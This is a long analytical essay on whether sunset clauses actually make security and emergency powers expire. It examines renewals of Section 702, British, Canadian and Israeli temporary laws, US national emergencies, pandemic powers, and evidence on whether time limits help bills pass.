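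A short extension can also give legislators time to finish a better law. In December 2023 Congress extended Section 702 for four months, and in April 2024 it passed the act that put new limits on FBI searches. Repeated extensions with no hearings or votes on amendments, however, suggest that leaders are avoiding a decision. Early hearings, votes on amendments and a changed law at the end would show that they are using the time to negotiate.

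Short extensions can also distort the count of renewals. If each vote counts as a renewal, April 2026 had two, although Section 702 lapsed within two months.

A must-pass bill puts a different kind of pressure on opponents. Leaders attach the renewal to a bill that members cannot afford to reject, so anyone who wants to end the power has to vote against the whole bill. Congress did this in December 2023, when it put the four-month extension in section 7902 of the annual defence authorization act. A member who voted for that act may have supported the surveillance, or may only have wanted to fund the armed forces. (The vote does not distinguish between the two.)

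Attaching a renewal to a larger bill makes little difference if the renewal would pass on its own. A separate vote on the renewal, or a failed attempt to remove it from the larger bill, would help to show whether it had enough support. The longer renewal of April 2024 passed in its own act, so the defence bill can explain the four extra months but not the two years that followed. One example is also weak evidence of how often leaders use the tactic, and they could use it to restrict powers too. If Congress attached a new limit on surveillance to a defence bill, the president would find the limit harder to veto.

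### Agencies built around a power

Once agencies have a power, they train staff, buy equipment and plan operations around it. Other parts of government come to rely on the information it produces. Ending the power therefore disrupts more work at the second deadline than at the first, even if the agency could have managed without it at the start. Officials can truthfully tell legislators that a lapse would be disruptive without showing that the power was the best way to do the job.

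Section 702 illustrates this reliance. Baker (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that information from it regularly contributes to 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the summary of intelligence prepared for the president. The dispute over FBI searches concerns a small part of the programme, since the searchable database, according to Baker, contains communications from only 3.2% of the programme's targets. Legislators who object to those searches therefore have to threaten the much larger programme to get changes.

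The 60% figure could mean that Section 702 is exceptionally valuable, or that agencies have come to use it in place of other sources. A lapse could help distinguish between these explanations by showing how well agencies can replace the lost information. After Section 702 lapsed in 2026, Adam Klein, the director of the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, called the lapse "an untested experiment" in the center's *FISA Section 702 Lapses in Congress*. He expected it to harm national security.

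*The Obama War Powers Legacy* (Ingber 2017) examines bureaucratic norms and other forces inside the executive that entrench its power when one president succeeds another. These forces could lead a new president to request the renewal of inherited powers.

If an agency's reliance on a power explains its renewal, heavily used powers should be renewed more often than rarely used ones, and the agency's staff and spending on a power should grow before its deadlines. If rarely used powers are renewed just as often, that would count against this explanation. The British measures that Parliament renewed in 2016 are a possible counter-example, because they apply to individual suspects. The Home Secretary had imposed six new ones in the previous three months, so they were used far less than a programme that supplies more than half of a president's daily briefings.

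### Party discipline

In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the government usually controls the lower house of parliament. Andrew Lynch points out that this limits parliament's ability to resist the government's demands for new security laws, and it should make renewals easier too. Ministers ask their own party to approve the renewal, and its members have strong reasons to agree, because a rebellion would embarrass the government and could harm their careers. There is also little reason to attend the debate when everyone knows the result in advance.

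The president has no such control over Congress, so party discipline cannot explain most American renewals. Party discipline may not be needed in Britain either when the parties agree. In 2016 Labour supported the renewal, and the Scottish National Party's representative on the committee did not ask for a vote, though he had complained about the lack of information. The government would probably have won even if it had allowed its own members a free vote.

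A free vote that produced the same result would show that party discipline had not decided it. Discipline would also be weak if many government members voted against renewals, or if ministers withdrew a renewal because they expected to lose. The House of Lords is a partial comparison, although by convention its members do not vote down orders of this kind. Blackbourn reports that Baroness Miller nevertheless forced a vote against renewing control orders in 2009 and lost by 135 to 48. Baroness Hamwee did the same a year later and lost by 57 to 49.

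## The view that drafting and review decide

Molloy and colleagues think defenders and critics of sunset clauses both overstate how much the clause itself determines what happens at the deadline. In their view, the clause has served its purpose once it makes the legislature decide again, so if legislators renew a bad power without examining it, the fault lies with the drafting or the review.

The main evidence for this view is that similar clauses have led to very different debates. Vermeulen, Deering and McCarthy, in *Report on Legal Understandings of Impact, Legitimacy and Effectiveness in Counter-Terrorism*, compared laws in Australia, Canada, India, Britain and the United States. They found informed debates in Australia and Canada, where they thought renewal was neither automatic nor easy, unlike in Britain. Canada is a doubtful example, because both houses could extend the powers by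 resolution, and Forcese calls the 2007 debate acrimonious and at times simplistic. Australia fits better, since a committee held public hearings and the government accepted some of the changes the committee proposed.

### The constitutional case for an expiry date

The legal scholars Antonios Kouroutakis and Sofia Ranchordás explain why a sunset clause is worth drafting well. In *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority*, Kouroutakis (2020) argues that when one branch of government transfers authority to another, an expiry date makes it clear to everyone when that authority will end. It also allows a full evaluation of the transfer, which reduces the risk of abuse. Kouroutakis also finds sunset clauses useful when a legislature creates a new authority that is experimental or might upset the separation of powers.

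Temporary laws may make the law less predictable, but Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and can make the law more certain in the long run.

Kouroutakis and Ranchordás do not think an expiry date is enough. They write in *Snoozing Democracy* that repeated renewal without proper reconsideration has turned the temporary suspension of rights into "democracy's snooze button". They propose three safeguards. The legislature should define the emergency strictly, so that the power cannot outlast it. The power should last only long enough to deal with the crisis and gather information about it. An evaluation should then follow, preferably by an independent commission that publishes its results where national security allows. The rule on duration is easier to apply to a flood than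 to terrorism, which has no clear end.

### Faults in the wording

Molloy and colleagues first criticise clauses that leave readers unsure what will expire and when. Section 224 of the PATRIOT Act began with an exception and then listed the sections that would survive, so a reader had to work out which ones would end. Canada's deadline was the fifteenth sitting day after 31 December 2006, a date readers could not work out without knowing Parliament's calendar. Molloy and colleagues prefer the wording of a Scottish coronavirus act, under which "Part 1 expires on 30 September 2020".

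Clear wording matters to people who must obey the law, but it probably has little effect on whether a power ends. Canada's investigative powers lapsed despite the awkward deadline. Britain's 28-day limit on detention before charge also lapsed, although Molloy and colleagues call the dates in its sunset clause "a mystery". Legislators and officials presumably knew when the powers would expire.

Which powers are set to expire may matter more. Vermeulen and colleagues warn that if the choice is arbitrary, equally problematic powers without a deadline can gain an "aura of normality", as if they needed no further review.

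Some clauses have no fixed date. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, cites research finding that 32.35% of sunset clauses in Israeli legislation depend on an event, such as the end of the parliamentary term. Gangur classifies these clauses by how easily the public can find out that the event has happened. The passage of another statute is easy to verify because it appears in the statute book. An imaginary law that ends when it no longer serves the public interest is at the other extreme, since nobody would know who decides. Gangur also gives the example of an anti-terrorism law that ends when the authorities know that the danger has passed, which would let the executive choose its own deadline.

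Letting ministers extend the powers is a more serious fault. Vermeulen and colleagues call the annually renewable clause on British control orders "very weak" because it set no final date and did not require a parliamentary committee to review the powers comprehensively. The 2001 act that allowed indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects also let ministers ask for annual extensions, but none could run past 10 November 2006.

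Many clauses also give no criteria for renewal. Canada's act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 required a vote of both houses for an extension but didn't specify what legislators had to establish first. A law could instead require evidence that, for example, the police had used the power in cases where an ordinary warrant would have been too slow. Legislators could still renew a power that failed this test, but they would have to explain why.

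Reviewers can't apply even good criteria without data. Ranchordás (2021) argues in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design limits the internal validity of experimental laws, meaning how confidently one can attribute a result to the law. Suppose a country gives every police force a new search power on the same day and has no earlier records. If arrests rise, nobody can tell whether the power or some other change was responsible. Starting in half the districts, or recording arrests for a year beforehand, would give reviewers something to compare.

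### Faults in the review

A review can come too late to affect the vote. The Canadian committees that finished in early 2007 should have reported by the end of 2005, more than a year before the powers were due to expire. A review can also come too early, before there is enough evidence. Molloy and colleagues mention three to five years as a common interval, but would adjust it for each law.

Time for debate is often short as well. At the first six-month review of Britain's Coronavirus Act, MPs had 90 minutes to debate powers that included banning gatherings and detaining people who might be infectious. The government also published reports on the act every two months, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that they contained little detail and did not address the act's effects on equality or human rights. The Better Government Initiative, a British group concerned with the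 quality of policymaking, had suggested in 2009 that laws passed quickly might need more frequent scrutiny. The Coronavirus Act shows that frequent reviews can still be superficial, and Molloy and colleagues point out that a proper review takes time and resources.

The body that uses a power is often the one that reviews it, and it has a reason to present the results favourably. For sensitive laws, Molloy and colleagues suggest an independent reviewer and cite Britain's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act of 2011 as an example. As passed, the act required the home secretary to appoint a reviewer, who would report on each calendar year. The home secretary then had to lay each report before Parliament.

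The House of Commons committee debated this same act for only 32 minutes in 2016. Independent reviewers cannot make legislators use the information they supply. The law did not link the annual reports to the vote on renewal, so critics of the law could say that the review clause was still incomplete. But if every uninformed renewal counts as proof of poor drafting, no evidence could ever show that good drafting fails.

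Reviews are also expensive. Molloy and colleagues cite Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of American states that periodically reviewed their agencies and could close them. Twelve states had given up these reviews, partly because of the cost, lobbying by interest groups and low public participation.

### Why legislators struggle with security law

Forcese's study of the Canadian review explains why legislators may examine a law poorly even when they have a duty to do so. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act created a new definition of terrorist activity, new financial offences and new secrecy rules, and amended more than a dozen other federal laws. Parliament passed it in just over two months. Debate centred on a few controversial subjects, including preventive arrest and the effect on charities, while the technical parts on signals intelligence and terrorist financing received little attention.

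Responsibility for the subject was also divided among the committees that dealt with justice, immigration, privacy and national security, and no officer of Parliament covered all of it. Separate watchdogs reviewed the intelligence service and the signals intelligence agency, but the national police had no equivalent. Committees therefore relied on their own judgment, their research staff and outside witnesses, who often volunteered. Few Canadian academics specialised in the field.

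Legislators also find it hard to know how serious the threat is, which weakens their position when they ask for safeguards or more time. Those who object risk blame. In the 2007 debate, government MPs portrayed opponents of renewal as soft on terrorism.

An election can then disrupt the work. Of the ten MPs who sat on the Commons subcommittee, only four served both before and after the 2006 election, and only two of the five who wrote the majority report had been members throughout. The Senate committee, whose members did not face election, was more stable and heard about 140 witnesses, compared with 91 in the Commons. Its report proposed more substantial changes than the Commons report, which, for example, made no recommendation about a secrecy offence that a court had struck down. Forcese warns that sorting recommendations into major and minor is subjective, but the contrast suggests that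 continuity improves a review.

### The recommended procedure

Molloy and colleagues recommend a procedure that begins while the law is still a bill. Drafters should name the provisions that will expire and give a calendar date. They should also work out how the expiry would affect people and cases, and add transitional rules where necessary. The bill should then require a review and specify what it will cover, when it will take place, who will conduct it and how.

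The review should have specific questions to answer, because a general instruction lets reviewers avoid controversial questions. Molloy and colleagues use a climate law from the Australian state of Tasmania as a model. Under that law, reviewers must assess how far the act is achieving its objectives and whether further legislation is necessary, and the minister must consult business, scientific, environmental and community bodies.

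Forcese would add an independent expert's assessment before the parliamentary committee begins its work. The expert could identify problems that committee members might miss, and the published findings would remain available if the committee's membership changed. The committee would then give the process the democratic legitimacy an expert lacks.

The table applies these recommendations to an imaginary surveillance power that begins on 1 July 2026 and expires five years later.

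| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | The legislature names the expiring sections, sets the date and writes the review into the law. |
| From July 2026 | Agencies record each use of the power and its result. |
| January 2030 | An independent reviewer with access to secret material begins taking evidence. |
| September 2030 | The reviewer publishes a report, and the government responds. |
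| October 2030 to March 2031 | A parliamentary committee hears witnesses and recommends renewal, amendment or expiry. |
| May 2031 | Both houses debate the recommendations and vote, with time for amendments. |
| 30 June 2031 | The power ends unless the legislature has renewed it. |

Starting the review in January 2030 leaves three and a half years of data to examine and almost eighteen months before the deadline. If the expert or the committee ran six months late, as can easily happen around an election, the legislature would have to vote before the review was complete.

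### Whether a government can control the review

The main objection is that a government strong enough to force through a renewal can also control the review. It can write a vague review clause, appoint a sympathetic reviewer, delay the report or ignore the findings. Forcese notes that majority governments in Canada usually get their bills through with few changes. Strong review clauses may therefore appear mainly where the government is already weak. If so, that weakness could explain both the clause and the result.

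Vermeulen and colleagues give this objection some support. They think terrorist attacks and the balance of parties often matter much more than whether a law has a sunset clause. Politics explains two outcomes in India better than drafting does. The Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2002 had a three-year limit, but a new government repealed it early to keep an election promise. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Parliament gave the authorities broad new powers with no sunset clause.

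Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 powers reach their deadlines and 400 of them do not work. Ordinary reviews identify 80% of the failures, and 90% of those findings arrive before the vote, so legislators know about 288 of the failures when they vote. With perfect reviews, they would know about all 400. The table shows how many failed powers end, depending on how often legislators act on the findings.

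| | Ordinary review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators end half of the powers they know have failed | 144 | 200 |
| Legislators end one in twenty of them | 14 | 20 |

With a perfect review, 56 more powers end if legislators are willing to act, but only six more end if the government can nearly always secure renewal. Good review therefore matters most when the result of the vote is uncertain.

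The reply to this objection is that the government does not always control the terms of the review. It may need votes quickly when it first asks for a power, so opponents have a chance to demand an independent review. A later government would have to change the law openly to avoid that review. The statute can also limit who conducts the review. Australia's Sheller Committee, which reviewed counter-terrorism laws in 2005 and 2006, had to include a retired judge, the privacy and human rights commissioners, the ombudsman and two lawyers nominated by the national lawyers' body.

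Britain went further in its 2001 counter-terrorism act by tying expiry to the review. A committee of senior figures had to report within two years, and any section it named would lapse six months later unless both houses had debated the report. Although a minister had appointed its members, the committee used its 2003 report to urge Parliament to repeal indefinite detention, and it named the whole act for expiry. The government defended the act in a discussion paper. Both houses debated the report in early 2004, which kept the act in force without the government having to win a vote.

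These cases show that a government may not follow a review even when the review is independent. Australia's government rejected the Sheller Committee's report. The British report had some influence, because a parliamentary human rights committee relied on it when criticising indefinite detention. But Parliament replaced that power only after Britain's highest court found it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

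In Canada, majorities on both parliamentary committees that reviewed preventive arrest and investigative hearings recommended extending them. But the government lacked a majority in the Commons, and the opposition parties voted the extension down, ending the powers. Separating the effect of a review from that of the balance of parties would require comparing well-reviewed and poorly reviewed powers under governments of similar strength.

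## How many temporary laws expire

The three views of sunset clauses rest mostly on studies of individual powers, which scholars tend to choose because the powers were controversial. Measuring how often deadlines end powers requires counting many temporary laws, and few such counts exist. Gersen noted in 2007 that nobody had made a comprehensive one. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's study of the Israeli parliament, still described "a dearth of empirical studies" of how legislatures use temporary laws.

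### The Israeli parliament

Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament elected in 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. The Israeli journalist Kotler Hadari (2020) reports in *The political turmoil* that the Knesset passed only a few dozen temporary laws in Israel's first thirty years, but 165 in the first decade of this century and more than 170 in the next. In 2020, during the pandemic and a long political crisis, 50 of the 74 laws it passed in eight months were temporary. Temporary laws may appeal partly because Israeli government bills with sunset clauses pass more often than government bills in general, as Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) found in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*.

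Most of the temporary laws in the 2018 study had expired. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov says this challenges the common assumption that legislatures rarely let such laws end, and suggests that temporary laws may be a useful way to end policies. The finding is the best evidence against that assumption, but the summary gives no figure, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and it does not separate security laws from the rest.

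The share of temporary laws that have expired also depends on when the researcher stops counting. Suppose a parliament has passed 300 temporary laws, of which 200 have reached a deadline and 160 have expired. The expired laws are 53% of the total but 80% of those that have reached a deadline. Because the Knesset passed so many of its temporary laws recently, the expired share of all of them could understate how many will eventually end.

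Counting expired laws can also overstate the effect of deadlines. A law that the Knesset extended for ten years and then let lapse would count as expired, and so might one that it replaced with a permanent law. Some temporary laws are worded so that their duration is ambiguous. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that he and his colleagues had found 68 of them.

### Laws that end with the event

Many temporary laws deal with a single event or a passing problem, so nobody has much reason to renew them. Israel's first temporary law, passed in 1949, let the speaker of the Knesset exercise the president's powers while the president was abroad, because the country had not yet arranged for a deputy. Another provided for hunting permits to reduce the number of crows.

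Legislatures can let most temporary laws expire and still keep most temporary security powers. Suppose 80 of every 100 temporary laws deal with short-lived problems and 90% of these expire, while the other 20 grant security powers and only 25% of these expire. The legislature would let 77 of the 100 laws expire but keep 15 of the 20 that grant security powers.

Some of Israel's temporary security measures have been extended for years. One lets security guards take their work guns home. The public security minister could extend it without a vote, and by 2020 had been doing so for five years. At a High Court hearing that August, Justice Menachem Mazuz asked the state's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" The Knesset itself had also extended the state of emergency every year since the government declared it in 1948. Bar-Siman-Tov thinks that members approve extensions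 more easily because they have approved the law before.

Israel's temporary citizenship law shows how much the date of a count can matter. The Knesset passed it in 2003, at first for one year, to deny most Palestinians from the occupied territories the right to live in Israel with their Israeli spouses. It kept extending the law until July 2021, when a 59–59 vote let it lapse. In March 2022 the Knesset passed a new version, which a count made at the end of 2021 would have missed.

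There is little American data to compare with the Israeli figures. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis in law and economics, concludes that legislators "rubber-stamped" most of the sunset laws that American campaigners promoted in the 1970s to limit the size of government, and that this changed in the early 2000s, when Congress began to pass temporary tax cuts. The thesis analyses 1,025 bills from a single Congress to test why legislators choose temporary laws, but it does not count how many of those laws expired. Its account of tax and government agencies is another reason to doubt that one expiry rate applies to all subjects.

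### National emergencies in the United States

The longest series of emergency renewals comes from the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. When Congress began work on it, a national emergency declared in 1933 was still formally in force, and a Senate committee had found about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive emergency powers. The act gives the president broad discretion to declare an emergency. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), a declaration gives the president access to powers in 137 provisions, including the power to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and to take over communications facilities.

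Congress adopted section 202(d) to prevent another emergency from lasting forty years. Under this rule, an emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president gives notice, during the ninety days before, that it will continue. The president's message to Congress in congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) cites the rule.

Like a sunset clause, this rule makes expiry the default, but it lets the person who holds the power renew it. As first passed, the act let Congress end an emergency at any time without the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed that check in *Chadha* when it ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2025), Goitein agreed with the NPR host Steve Inskeep's suggestion that the court had removed the check on the president's power but left the power itself.

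The Brennan Center, the American law and policy institute where Goitein works, lists every declaration in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The table classifies the 91 declarations on that list by their status on 24 June 2026.

| Status | Declarations |
|---|---|
| In force after at least one renewal | 44 |
| In force and less than a year old | 3 |
| Ended by a president | 32 |
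| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Lapsed because no president renewed them | 5 |
| Unclear | 6 |

Excluding new and unclear declarations, 38 of 82 (46%) had ended, but only five of those ended because of the deadline. A president can renew an emergency alone, and the dates on the list suggest that presidents had done so about 800 times by June 2026. Emergencies therefore lapsed at fewer than 1% of the anniversaries they reached.

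Even those five are weak evidence that the deadline restrains presidents. One emergency, which protected Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons, expired in June 2013, but the president had declared a new one covering the same property a year earlier. Another, declared in April 1980, prohibited transactions with Iran, but the president revoked the prohibitions before its first anniversary. Two that Donald Trump declared in 2020, on electricity equipment and critical minerals, reached their first anniversaries under Joe Biden, who did not renew them. The fifth concerned the 2009 influenza pandemic.

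By contrast, another Iran emergency, declared in 1995, lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president had issued the previous notice in January 2017 and the next one did not come until March 2018. This appears in the list as a technical lapse. The government then renewed the emergency in the usual way, and it remains in force.

#### The emergencies that continue

The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), issued on 3 November, extended it for a forty-seventh time. According to the notice, the emergency continues because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still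 implementing their January 1981 agreements.

The emergency declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also still in force. Trump renewed it in September 2026 for the twenty-fifth year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Of the 44 renewed emergencies in force in June 2026, 24 were more than ten years old, and 12 of those were more than twenty.

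The total has grown because presidents declare emergencies faster than they end them. In February 2019, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, counted 30 emergencies in force and 21 that had ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). By June 2026, at least 47 were in force. The two lists do not match exactly, partly because it is debatable whether to count orders that modify an earlier emergency separately, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. Goitein reports that Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with eleven in Biden's four years.

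These figures reflect the use of economic sanctions more than police or surveillance powers. Most of the declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets presidents block transactions and freeze property in response to foreign threats. Goitein argues that presidents have treated the act from the beginning as a general authority to impose sanctions, and that Congress has largely accepted this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 39 of the 69 emergencies that had relied on the act by January 2024 were continuing, and such emergencies often last nearly a decade. Renewing sanctions on a hostile government may be sensible, but it is hard to call a situation an emergency after forty-seven years.

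#### What ended the others

Presidents usually ended emergencies because the foreign situation or their own policy had changed. George H. W. Bush ended those on Nicaragua and Panama in 1990 and the one on South Africa in 1991. Some emergencies also ended when the presidency changed hands after an election. Biden ended the southern border emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump ended one on violence in the West Bank on his first day back in January 2025.

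Several of these endings did not last. Trump declared the border emergency again in January 2025. In February 2025 he declared a new emergency over the International Criminal Court, almost four years after Biden had ended the first. An emergency on Burma ended in 2016 and another began in 2021. Between 1983 and 2001 presidents declared six emergencies under the title "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". They revoked the first five, but the sixth, from August 2001, remains in force. Because some subjects appear on the list several times, counting declarations exaggerates how often the government gave up the powers.

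Emergencies declared over a single domestic event were shorter. The one declared after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 suspended a law on construction workers' wages in the affected area, and the president revoked that emergency after eight weeks. The influenza emergency lapsed after a year. The emergency of September 2001 also began with a single event, but when it was renewed, the threat of another attack easily replaced that event as the reason for keeping the powers.

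### Pandemic powers

The emergency powers taken during the COVID-19 pandemic are the best evidence that such powers can end on a large scale. In Britain, Parliament did not use its six-monthly votes to end the Coronavirus Act 2020 early. In March 2021, for instance, MPs voted 484 to 76 to keep the temporary provisions for another six months.

Ministers nevertheless removed parts of the act before the two-year deadline. In December 2020 they ended provisions, never used in England, that were meant to cover staff shortages in mental health services. They ended several more in July 2021, and 20 provisions had expired by December 2021. Many of the rest expired automatically in March 2022. Ministers extended five for six months, and the last temporary provisions lapsed in September 2022.

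By a count of provisions, this was a qualified success for the sunset clause. The five extended provisions included rules for remote court hearings, which the government planned to make permanent through another act. Some parts of the Coronavirus Act never had a deadline and stayed in force. More importantly, ministers had made most of the lockdown and quarantine rules under a separate, permanent law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, as the former Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption pointed out in September 2020. The individual rules ended, but a future government can use the same law to make new ones.

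In the United States, presidents renewed the national emergency declared in March 2020 at each anniversary, so it did not expire at its yearly deadline. Congress ended it by joint resolution in April 2023, after three years. It is the only emergency on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended rather than a president.

Israel's record is more mixed. The government won approval for the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to track citizens' phones for 21 days, but by November 2020 the permission ran until January 2021. A measure that let detained suspects attend court hearings by phone or video was meant to last a few weeks but continued for another year. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that the Knesset set short periods early in the pandemic and longer ones later. Most of the temporary laws had no extension procedure, and the few that did usually let the government extend them with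 little involvement from the Knesset. *Temporary COVID laws* (2025) examines whether the pandemic changed how the Knesset used temporary laws and whether such bills passed faster, not how many of the laws ended.

Pandemic powers probably ended more readily than counter-terrorism powers for reasons that have little to do with how the laws were drafted. Lockdowns restricted nearly everyone, so most voters gained when they stopped, whereas detention and surveillance powers mainly affect suspects and people who do not know the state is watching them. Infection and death counts were also public, so legislators could see the danger falling without relying on an intelligence agency. A government could declare the emergency over with little fear that a single event would prove it wrong the next day.

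If this explanation is right, the pandemic is a poor guide to powers against a threat that is secret or has no clear end. It may be a better guide to powers that visibly burden many people. The British case is not conclusive, because ministers were willing to end much of the act themselves. Stronger evidence would be a pandemic power that expired at its deadline even though the government wanted to keep it.

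### What nobody has counted

No one appears to have published an expiry rate for security powers across several countries. To calculate one, researchers would have to list every temporary security power a legislature granted, including the obscure ones, and record what happened at each deadline. They would have to follow each lapsed power for years, as the Israeli citizenship law shows, and check whether officials could do the same thing under another law, as British ministers could with lockdowns. They would also need to record changes made at renewal.

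An expiry rate would still not measure the effect of the deadline, because legislatures also repeal permanent laws. If, for example, 30% of temporary security powers ended within ten years, and legislatures repealed 20% of comparable permanent powers in the same time, sunset clauses could account for only about 10 of those 30 percentage points. The effect might be even smaller if legislators put deadlines mainly on powers they already doubt, since those powers would be more likely to end anyway.

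## Whether a time limit helps a power pass

Some powers might not exist without a sunset clause, a possible effect that comparing temporary powers with permanent ones leaves out. Legislators who worry about civil liberties often ask for a deadline in return for their votes, and in 2001 the American and Canadian governments both accepted deadlines on disputed counter-terrorism powers. If a deadline wins enough votes to pass a bill that would otherwise have failed, and later legislatures renew the power without correcting it, the cautious members have helped to create a lasting power that they could have blocked. Berman describes this sunset paradox as the hidden drawback of such clauses.

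Whether time limits leave more security powers in force depends on how many extra powers pass because of them and how many powers later end. Suppose a government proposes 100 security powers, and the legislature never repeals a permanent one.

| | Powers passed | Ended at a deadline | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset clauses | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Sunset clauses, and a quarter of the powers end | 60 | 15 | 45 |
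| Sunset clauses, and half of the powers end | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Sunset clauses that win no extra votes, and a quarter end | 40 | 10 | 30 |

If 40 powers would pass without sunset clauses and 60 with them, the clauses reduce the number left in force only if more than a third of the 60 end at their deadlines. In general, if a power's chance of passing is *a* without a sunset clause and *b* with one, the share that ends must exceed 1 − *a*/*b*. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reported that most Israeli temporary laws have expired, so the share is probably high enough for many kinds of law, though it may not be for security laws.

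Lauenroth rejects the idea that sunset clauses cause overreach. On the view he disputes, a deadline leads legislators to look for a quick fix instead of asking what balance between security and liberty would be best in the long term. Lauenroth thinks this mistakes correlation for cause. Congress tends to overreact after a catastrophe, and it sometimes adds a sunset clause because members suspect they are overreacting. Harsh laws and sunset clauses would then appear together even if the clauses made no law harsher. His evidence is the war authorizations of 2001 and 2002, which had no deadline.

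These two examples do not show that a deadline never makes a difference, just as lung cancer in people who have never smoked does not show that smoking is harmless. Lauenroth also writes that overreach is just as frequent in permanent security laws, but offers only these examples rather than a count. A sunset clause could also broaden a law that would have passed anyway, if members drop their objections to a section once it has a deadline.

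### Passage rates

Bills with sunset clauses pass more often than permanent bills. Fagan and Bilgel's *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (2015) studied 1,025 bills chosen at random from those introduced in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% had a time limit. Congress passed 13% of these and 5% of the permanent bills, according to Underhill and Ayres's *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022).

The gap could understate how much a sunset clause helps a bill pass if sponsors add the clause because the bill is in trouble. It could overstate the effect if they use sunset clauses for uncontroversial bills that would have passed anyway.

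To separate these effects, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had. The method works if family size affects whether a legislator includes a sunset clause but has no other connection with whether the bill passes. They estimated the effect of a sunset clause on passage at 60% on average and about 20% for bills that already include one. Underhill and Ayres take the lower figure to be the effect of adding a second sunset clause, but it may instead be the effect of a single clause on bills whose sponsors chose to include it.

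If 60% is a proportional increase, a bill with a 5% chance of passing would have an 8% chance with a sunset clause. Sunset clauses would then reduce the number of powers in force only if more than 37.5% of the powers passed with them ended at their deadlines. If the increase were 20%, the threshold would be about 17%.

These estimates are open to doubt because legislators with larger families may also be older and more senior, and senior members may find it easier to pass bills. Most of the bills in the sample also had little chance of becoming law, whereas a government's security bill after an attack already has a good chance, so a sunset clause can't raise that chance by much.

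Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses passed at a higher rate, but this is also hard to interpret, since some of those bills dealt with brief problems that few people disputed. Their evidence on motives is more direct. They found that governments used temporary laws to overcome objections in parliament and within the government, and to avoid scrutiny by the media, the public and the courts. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that some Knesset members had said openly that they would support a law as a temporary measure but oppose it as a permanent one. Others did not realise that a temporary law is a law in the full sense.

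Bar-Siman-Tov thinks legislators see a short law as less harmful and expect to vote on it again soon. To show that a short law can still do lasting harm, he imagines a two-month law under which the state cuts off thieves' hands. The constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai adds that legislators have learned to pass doubtful laws as temporary measures, because a court is more likely to find a temporary restriction of rights proportionate.

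Temporary bills go through the same readings in the Knesset as permanent ones, so they can pass faster only if they meet less opposition or seem more urgent. *Temporary COVID laws* compares how often and how quickly the two kinds of bill pass. The pandemic complicates the comparison because many temporary bills were also emergency measures that ministers wanted passed quickly.

### What people accept when a measure is temporary

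Between August and November 2016, Motsenok and colleagues ran three survey experiments with Jewish Israelis from an online panel. Participants read about an invented policy that would let the domestic security service use physical means when interrogating Jewish citizens in terrorism cases, then said whether they would approve it. The researchers decided at random who saw a sunset clause, so a sponsor's reasons for adding one could not distort the result.

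In the first experiment, 1,206 people each read one of 20 versions of a policy, which differed in how long it would last and how long it had already been in force. When the policy was new, 60.2% of people approved the time-limited versions and 55.0% approved the permanent one. That difference could easily be due to chance, because only about 240 people judged a new policy, and about 60 of them saw the permanent version. By a rough calculation, the true effect of a time limit could be anything from lowering approval by 9 points to raising it by 20.

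The second experiment, with 402 people, gives a more precise estimate. In it, 53.3% approved of a six-month policy and 52.6% approved of a policy with no stated limit. A time limit therefore made little or no difference to approval among people who saw only one version.

In each experiment, about 11% of opponents changed their minds when the researchers offered them a shorter term, though in the second that meant only about ten people. Motsenok and colleagues point out that a shift of 11% of votes could decide the outcome, but the figure is a share of opponents and amounts to about 5% of everyone asked. In a 120-seat parliament divided 57 to 63 against a bill, winning over 11% of the opponents would move seven votes and pass the bill by 64 to 56. If the division were 45 to 75, the same offer would move eight votes and the bill would still fail.

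Offering a time limit can also reduce support. In the second experiment, more than a quarter of the people who had approved the policy with no time limit then rejected the six-month version, and total approval fell to 43.2%. Some of them may have preferred the permanent policy.

In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the options together. They could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary terms. Of these people, 43.8% chose a temporary term, 17.5% chose permanent approval and 38.7% rejected the policy. Motsenok and colleagues attribute this to the compromise effect, the tendency to prefer an option that lies between two extremes.

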